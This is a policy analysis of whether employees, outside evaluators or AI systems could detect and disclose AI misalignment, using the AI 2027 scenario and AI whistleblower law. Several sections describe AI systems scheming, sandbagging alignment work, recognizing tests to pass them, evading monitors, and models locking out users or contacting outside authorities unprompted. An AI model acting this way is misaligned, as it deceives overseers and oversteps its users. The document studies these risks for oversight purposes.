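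The benefit of repeated disclosures again depends heavily on their being independent. In the earlier example, where conditions are equally likely to be good or bad for every step, one disclosure has a 31% chance of succeeding. If the same conditions persist through five disclosures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%, the average of about 99% in good conditions and 15% in bad ones. Further leaks help little when the same obstacle, such as a president who has made up his mind, stops each of them.

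Crediting an early disclosure with every later law overstates its effect, just as counting only one year understates it. Australia barred children under 16 from social media accounts in December 2025. The documents Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021 may have contributed, but so did four more years of research, lawsuits and campaigning by parents.

Slow effects would help little in *AI 2027*, where the Oversight Committee votes within weeks. A disclosure years earlier could still matter in that scenario if it led to laws or inspections that were already working when the dangerous model arrived. The view that disclosure changes little is therefore most convincing for a single leak late in a race, and less so for a series of disclosures that starts while AI is still fairly weak.

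### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about four things, and evidence bears on each of them.

Some people expect disclosure to lead to restraint and others expect it to lead to racing, but both groups assume that employees will have convincing evidence to show. Critics who think disclosure would change little doubt this, especially once AI systems do most of the research and monitoring, because insiders can't reveal what no one has noticed.

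Employees who have seen the evidence may not disclose it because they lack legal protection or fear losing money and colleagues. In a classified project, they may also face prison. If these obstacles deter enough employees, disclosure will change little, regardless of how people would have reacted to it.

Executives and officials might learn something new from a disclosure or feel pressure they can't wait out. They might instead react mainly to how powerful the AI is, or hardly react because they already knew what was disclosed.

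**Response of rivals.** A competitor might agree to slow down, try harder to catch up, or carry on as before.

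## Whether insiders could see misalignment in an automated AI project

In *AI 2027*, AIs are doing nearly all of OpenBrain's research when its alignment team notices signs of Agent-4's scheming that it could easily have missed. No real company was known to have automated its research that far by late 2026. Anthropic had partly automated its research, and had published enough about its operations to give an idea of what its employees still saw.

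### How much of the work people still see

Someone who writes a program by hand knows roughly what it does, while someone who asks an AI to write it knows only what they asked for and what they read afterwards. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

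The typical engineer at Anthropic was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines regardless of quality. It is a better measure of the burden on reviewers, who have to read the low-quality lines too. Human review has become a bottleneck there.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to incidents on claude.ai. Delegating review can therefore help people see more, at least when the errors are honest. The test could not measure what would happen if the models that wrote and reviewed the code shared a bad goal. A Claude model also judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. One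 employee wrote "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" about days when everything breaks.

Research is also becoming more automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, on which an AI leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much people see, because a supervisor could check every result or glance at a summary.

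Some of the automated work is safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Nobody could write such a simple rule to score whether Agent-4 is building a successor loyal to it.

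*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case, in which a company unknowingly replaces its safety researchers with a scheming AI. The people who should be raising concerns about the AI would then be reading reports it had written.

Monitoring is already mostly automated. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. It produces about 100,000 flags a week, so it must read 50 to 100 million transcripts in that time. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

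Employees still have some chance of seeing misalignment, because the 50 transcripts are supposed to be the most worrying ones and employees can look at others if they want to. But whether a person sees the important transcript depends mostly on how other models rank it.

People also have less time to think about what they do see. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a researcher who spends a week on an odd result misses two weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. At OpenBrain's 50 times, the researcher would miss almost a year's worth.

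All this favors the view that disclosure would change little, but it supports that view better as a forecast than as a description of 2026. That year, thousands of people at these companies were still giving the AI systems instructions and reading at least some of their answers.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside tests.

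Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. Their test catches a misaligned model 90% of the time, and an aligned model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model would recognize the test 90% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would pass 91% of the time, so a pass would lower the chance of misalignment only from 20% to about 19%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. When a model can recognize tests, a pass becomes much weaker evidence of alignment, but a failure keeps most of its value as evidence because it still needs an explanation. A long list of passed tests therefore gives managers less reassurance than they think, while an insider can still show people a failed test as evidence of a problem.

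In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of humans and 50% for guessing. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily cheat on it. The models in the study are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

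Researchers can partly get around this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI looked for two kinds of cheating by a model on programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, became harder to monitor. This weakened what may be the best evidence OpenAI's employees had about the model's intentions, so a reassuring report based on that reasoning deserved less trust, even if Astra wasn't hiding anything.

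### What people could still check

Logs let people find things they missed earlier, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. This is good evidence for the hopeful view of disclosure, since news from one company led people at another to find what was already in their files. Searching logs works only if the AI can't change them and somebody has a reason to look. The officials in Veld's scenario do not have records that the AI can't change.

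Interpretability can sometimes find a goal that a model doesn't reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, using interpretability, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer could, and failed. The researchers had planted the objective and left traces of it in the training data, so a goal that arose by accident would be harder to find. Still, the experiment is some evidence that insiders could detect a hidden goal and that outsiders without similar access would struggle to.

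Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company and should know how tests go wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, who will also report incidents.

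Outside reviewers have already found problems at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before it was fully automated. METR then found a large speedup in its November assessment, which, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected. This was partly because progress looked much steadier to anyone who could see only the released models.

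The public saw less than METR did because of Anthropic's redactions. METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. People who think disclosure encourages racing would agree with him.

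Embedded evaluators support the hopeful view because evidence can get out without a leak. But Anthropic aims for them to understand its systems as well as the company does. If an AI has fooled the company's own safety staff, reviewers who see the same files and dashboards could easily be fooled too. They would mainly help when employees have noticed a problem and managers prefer to play it down.

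People may disagree about what the evidence shows even when they have plenty of it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. They were trying to measure the speed of research, which is surely easier than determining a model's goals.

### What companies should disclose, and to whom

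Writers on internal deployment mostly want companies to report to different audiences in different detail. Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing that internal models use |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
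| Safety measures | What monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to fool it; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; what the company will do if it sees worrying behavior |

They would publish summaries and redacted documents, and send the sensitive details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. They suggest updating the test scores with every major new internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

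The share of training changes that a human expert reviews seems the most useful number in the table for this subject. If it fell from 60% to 5% in a year, even people who don't understand the model could see that the company was relying on AIs to check other AIs. Disclosing this number would also reveal little about how to build anything. By contrast, a detailed account of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it, which is a good reason to keep that part confidential.

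Stix and colleagues would involve officials earlier, before a company uses a model internally. By then, they want the company to have tested the model for scheming and prepared a document on its abilities and safeguards for selected employees and government agencies. A special team would supervise internal use, and a board would oversee the decisions. They looked for precedents in industries such as pesticides and dangerous biological agents, where developers already have to deal with regulators over products that the public can't yet buy.

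They also recommend limiting who can use the most advanced models, possibly to people with security clearances. This protects against theft and misuse, but it reduces the number of people who might notice something wrong, which was already small at OpenBrain. Giving the evidence to an agency while withholding it from most of the staff makes sense only if the agency is at least as likely to act on it as the staff would be.

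Companies may find it easiest to publish measures of speed. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave internal figures for how well the company's models predict text, although OpenAI recognized that this would show competitors more clearly where it stood. The score, on which lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8. OpenAI admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The public could learn from such figures that progress was speeding up, or rivals could conclude that they should hurry, but the figures would not show whether a model was misaligned.

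### AI systems as whistleblowers

In an automated project, AIs would be the insiders best placed to see misalignment. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 supplies the first evidence against Agent-4, and a company might want its models to report such evidence routinely. Real models have sometimes gone further and tried to contact outsiders about the people they worked for.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic's safety report for two of its models, describes a model acting against users who appeared to be doing wrong. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction along the lines of "take initiative." The model then frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one test scenario, a drug company using the model was falsifying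 a clinical trial, and the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had not intended this behavior. It thought such behavior might be appropriate in principle but could easily go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied the causes more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They placed models as agents in various staged workplaces where the models came across misconduct, and recorded whether the models reported it to anyone outside without being asked. The reporting rate varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complicated or when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An executive who wanted to avoid being reported would presumably not include moral encouragement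 in the instructions, and real research agents have complicated tasks, so these results make it unlikely that a company's AIs would expose it by default.

False alarms are a serious problem. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations, tries them on another and has the results graded. In a trial of Petri on 14 models, some tried to report an organization for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so even if only one in a million led to a mistaken report, there would be more than a thousand such reports a month. A real warning about a scheming model could go unnoticed among them for a long time.

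The best argument for allowing AI whistleblowing is that it could preserve a check on the abuse of power. People who want to do something terrible with an organization have always needed staff, any of whom might refuse to help or expose the plan. Automation removes that check unless the AIs will sometimes do the same. An AI also has no career or shares to lose, and it may be the only one to have read the thousands of relevant files.

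But an AI often can't check whether what it has read is true, so anyone able to show it forged documents could use it to start a scandal. Companies would have reason to show their models less or to choose models that keep quiet, just as they can become more secretive after a human leak. A misaligned AI could also pose as a whistleblower, as Agent-4 does in Veld's scenario when it writes to foreign leaders about its own shutdown. Governments that had become used to honest reports from AIs would be easier to deceive. Training a model to go behind its developers' backs for good reasons may also make it more willing to do so for bad ones.

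For now, Anthropic wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows that such reporting could be justified in principle after other options had failed, but says that Claude's judgment isn't good enough, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. It also asks Claude to tell the people it works for about dangerous behavior by other AIs, or by itself, even if they haven't asked.

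That division seems right for *AI 2027*, where the suspect is an AI and the people who need to know are already inside the company. The hopeful view would be much stronger if models reliably reported on each other, because employees would then have evidence they could never have found by reading transcripts themselves. This fails if the reporting model shares the suspect's goals, so the monitor should probably be an older or differently trained system, as Agent-3 is. A company could send the monitor's reports to the embedded evaluators as well as to its own managers. The evaluators would make a true report harder to ignore, and they could dismiss most of the false alarms, such as the reports about candy.

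## Whether company employees could disclose what they saw

An employee who sees signs of misalignment still has to decide whether to risk the consequences of telling anyone. In early 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to accept very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Anyone who signed promised not to criticize OpenAI for the indefinite future, even on the basis of public facts. Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

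The news site Vox exposed the terms that May. OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce them. In July, insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. Transformer reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, though OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. The SEC was a natural place to complain because its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. No federal agency had a similar rule for reports about dangerous AI.

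Publicity worked quickly here, but OpenAI could drop a contract clause without slowing its research. The law stayed the same, and Bullock and Arnold point out that any frontier AI company could still propose similar terms, and that the threat of a lawsuit can silence someone even if the company would probably lose.

### Dangerous but legal

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and building a dangerous AI may not be illegal. The staff who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 made this complaint. Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with a company whose safety tests show that its new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards its employees consider easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. If a disaster followed, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applied,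 but an employee fired for telling a government agency about the tests beforehand might have no legal claim.

Courts can take years to settle whether a new technology breaks the law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999. Similar services with slightly different technology won in the lower courts until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005.

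The memo in *AI 2027* fits existing whistleblower law poorly because it accuses nobody of misconduct. An employee who disclosed it would need a law that protects warnings about danger whether or not anyone has done wrong.

### The rules in December 2026

By December 2026 several laws gave some protection to AI company employees who disclosed what they saw. California's SB 53, in force since January, was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to every industry. The EU's AI Act extends a general whistleblower directive from 2019 to breaches of the Act. Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

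| Rule | People it protects | What they may report | To whom | The press? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues with power to investigate | No | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, attorney's fees |
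| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislatures | No | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | A breach or likely breach of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities | Under some conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
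| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | No | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, commit a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the threshold of 50 deaths unprecedented, and notes that New York protects whistleblowers who warn of significant harm to even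 one person. An engineer worried about a new kind of system can't reasonably be expected to estimate whether the deaths it could cause would exceed California's threshold.

It is also unclear which employees may report such a risk. LawAI thinks the law's definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small team. Contractors, who often do safety testing for AI companies, are not covered. Earlier drafts included them, but later changes removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

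Every employee can report a violation of SB 53, because California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts. SB 53 requires companies to follow their published safety plans, to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An employee who can't prove that a model is dangerous may still be able to show that the company broke one of these rules.

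SB 53 also helps employees who sue. Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually give another reason for the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Under SB 53, employees only have to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the state's fine for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer under the law.

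New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers to tell the state about safety incidents, so employees there will have more violations to report. The state attorney general is already seeking reports from AI workers. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a September alert that invited them to use the office's secure portal, anonymously if they wished.

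The European rules are the only ones in the table that can protect someone who goes to a newspaper. The employee must usually have reported to the authorities first and received no adequate response, normally within three months. This requirement does not apply if the employee reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but would have trouble relying on European law to be reinstated after being fired from a job in California.

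Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, may change its whistleblowing law. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) explains that the law protects reports about a fixed list of wrongs, and the government has asked whether this list covers AI's risks to public safety and national security. The government is also reconsidering a rule that reports to regulators must be "substantially true", which is a higher standard than the one for reports to an employer. That standard would discourage an employee whose only evidence is odd test results.

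### The federal bills

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would remove several of these problems. It would cover contractors and former employees, set no minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify, and let people report to any member of Congress, whereas LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. It would also make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, including agreements that force an employee into private arbitration first. An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days.

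Double back pay may still be too little for AI researchers. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $800,000, less than half of what Kokotajlo risked in equity. The bill also provides for compensatory damages but doesn't mention lost shares, so courts would have to decide whether to include them.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its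 sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A newer proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for severe risks and report incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Act is part of a package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By December one of its authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her party had just won both chambers, so her version had better prospects than the original. A federal law that replaced SB 53 without protecting whistleblowers would leave Californian employees worse off.

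### An employee with the OpenBrain memo

Suppose OpenBrain is in California and one of its alignment researchers has the memo about Agent-4. The researcher is probably a covered employee under SB 53. Under that law, one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The memo describes something close to this, because Agent-4 appears to be doing alignment research badly on purpose during real work.

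The researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. OpenBrain's lawyers could reply that the noise tests have innocent explanations and that the feared harm is a gradual loss of control rather than a single incident. The researcher could argue instead that OpenBrain has discovered an incident and failed to report it within 15 days. Executives would deny discovering anything, but a court would ask whether the researcher's belief was reasonable, and colleagues who signed the same memo would be good witnesses.

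The researcher could then take the memo to California's attorney general with a fairly strong claim to protection. What the attorney general could do with it is much less clear. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, a small sum for OpenBrain, and gives the state no explicit power to stop an internal project. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public can't obtain it through a records request.

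A confidential report to officials would have almost the opposite effect of the leak in *AI 2027*. Officials would get the whole memo, with its caveats, instead of a headline. DeepCent would learn nothing about OpenBrain's progress unless somebody else leaked it, so the report would avoid much of the racing that a leak might cause. But there would be no public backlash, and public pressure helps change the committee's vote in the slowdown ending. A confidential report therefore depends on finding an official who already has the power and the will to act.

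The other laws offer less protection. Agent-4 has never been on the European market, so a breach of the AI Act would be hard to establish. The federal bill would protect employees who report to Congress, which could at least hold hearings. It also covers former employees, but that would not help the safety sympathizers OpenBrain pushed out in May, because Agent-4 did not exist until September. Nobody in California would have a clear right to give the memo to the New York Times, even in an emergency.

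OpenBrain's work for the government further weakens the researcher's position. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. By October, OpenBrain has worked for five months under a Department of Defense contract that requires security clearances. The researcher might find that the rules for classified work now applied instead of the state law.

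### What companies promise their staff

A company can offer more protection than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer criticizes the policy for giving too little detail on how it protects employees and for sending reports through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without cause, and they could lose large future payments, so a general promise of protection may not persuade them to report concerns.

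In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise covers public statements, which SB 53 doesn't protect, but it doesn't give permission to publish internal documents. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

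Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book criticizing the company. The federal bill would not have helped her promote it, because the bill voids only contracts that waive its own protections, and those protections don't cover books or interviews.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. When its campaign began in July 2025, five of the six companies it examined had not published a policy. The group's founder, Karl Koch, said one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he would not name the company. Published figures would be useful because employees can't tell from a policy whether anyone has used it safely. One insider told the group that they expected subtle consequences for making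 a report rather than dismissal. Policies and laws offer little protection against consequences such as no longer being invited to meetings.

The group also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information. This seems particularly well suited to AI, where a researcher may be unsure whether a test result is alarming or routine. It would work less well in the most important cases, because asking a useful question about the noise tests might require revealing that Agent-4 existed.

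SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses. LawAI warns that a company could often guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few employees are allowed to use the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't clearly forbid companies from trying to find out. At OpenBrain, the channel would add little, since the executives had already read the memo.

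### What moves employees to speak

Most insiders raise concerns within their own organization first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found this in a majority of the technology cases it collected, and about three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC had also raised their concerns internally. Transformer's reporter, who worked on the Snowden documents, writes that sources usually approach the press only after official channels have failed. A company that responds well to warnings can therefore prevent many leaks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

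*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result.

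Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, because so much of the industry's revenue comes from public programs. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The industries also differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

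Employees also seem more likely to speak up when they risk less by doing so. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety after states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. These benefits mean little to someone with $2 million in equity, but a rule that let departing employees keep their shares whatever they said should work the same way.

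These findings transfer only partly to misalignment. Fraud has a culprit and usually leaves documents that prove it, but a sign of misalignment may be only an ambiguous test result, and the researcher who sees it may wait for better evidence. Rewards are also harder to design. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but if a company builds a dangerous model without breaking the law, there is no penalty to share. Legislators would have to fund rewards some other way and decide whether to pay for warnings about disasters that never happen.

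### Trade secrets and false alarms

The main objection to wider protection is the risk to trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold think that the federal bill avoids this risk by protecting only reports made inside the company or to suitable officials. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence. But the disclosure must be for reporting a suspected violation of law, so the immunity, like ordinary whistleblower protection, doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Congress could extend it to reports of substantial dangers to public safety.

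False alarms are a weaker objection. If 1% of 10,000 employees made a mistaken report each year, officials would have about two a week to check, which an office with some technical staff could manage. Evidence from fraud cases is also mildly reassuring. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied court decisions that made it more or less rewarding to sue over fraud against the government. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, but the government also joined a larger share of them and more ended in settlements, which suggests that the additional claims were not mostly baseless.

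Both objections are stronger when the report goes to a newspaper, since nobody can withdraw a published secret or quietly dismiss a mistaken story. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should still depend on the warning rather than on who receives it. The EU's compromise seems better for AI, because it gives officials a chance to act privately and lets employees go to the public if officials don't act. But the usual three-month wait would be much too long in a fast-moving project. At OpenBrain's pace in October 2027, three months of research equals more than 12 years at the old speed, so an employee there would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger.

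## Whether people in a classified government AI project could disclose

An employee who leaks a company memo risks losing their job and perhaps a fortune in shares. In a nationalized AI project, the government would probably classify the memo, so the employee would also risk prison.

### What changes when the work is classified

Clearances let the government decide who may work on a project. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and officials can withdraw the clearance later. A researcher whose whole field had become classified would lose their career as well as their job if that happened.

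Compartmentation also becomes stricter, because sharing results with a colleague who isn't cleared for them can be illegal. If OpenBrain's work had been compartmented this way, one group might have had only the noise tests and another only the interpretability probes, and each might have thought its own results weren't worth a memo.

Resigning from the project wouldn't free people to speak about it. People with access to the most sensitive secrets generally promise to submit anything they write about their work for government review before publishing it, and the promise still applies after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government didn't claim it contained classified information.

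The criminal penalties come mainly from the Espionage Act of 1917, which forbids people to willfully give national defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each count can carry up to ten years in prison. The Act has no exception for disclosures that benefit the public, so courts decide guilt by what defendants knew and did, and treat good motives as irrelevant. Judges usually keep evidence about motives from the jury, as Daniel Ellsberg found when he tried to explain why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard. He argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies, not for people who inform the press, but a federal appeals court rejected his argument in 1988. Judges can still consider motives at sentencing.

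Opponents of a public-interest defense usually argue that one employee sees only part of a program and can't judge how much harm a disclosure will do. A trial about the benefits of the disclosure might also reveal more secrets. As a compromise, Canada lets people bound to secrecy plead the public interest if they first reported the matter internally and then to a review body, or if they had to act at once to prevent death or serious injury. But the defense covers only the exposure of an offense, so a Canadian researcher who revealed that a lawful AI project was extremely dangerous would have no more protection than an American one.

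### The lawful channels

Intelligence staff may give classified information to certain officials. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress, describes the main procedure, which dates from 1998. It covers employees and contractors of the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community. A whistleblower takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

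An inspector general can investigate and recommend changes but can't order an agency to stop what it is doing. Inspectors general may also be busy. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) found that six intelligence inspectors general received 5,794 complaints in two years and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the whole intelligence community, can block an investigation by the community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

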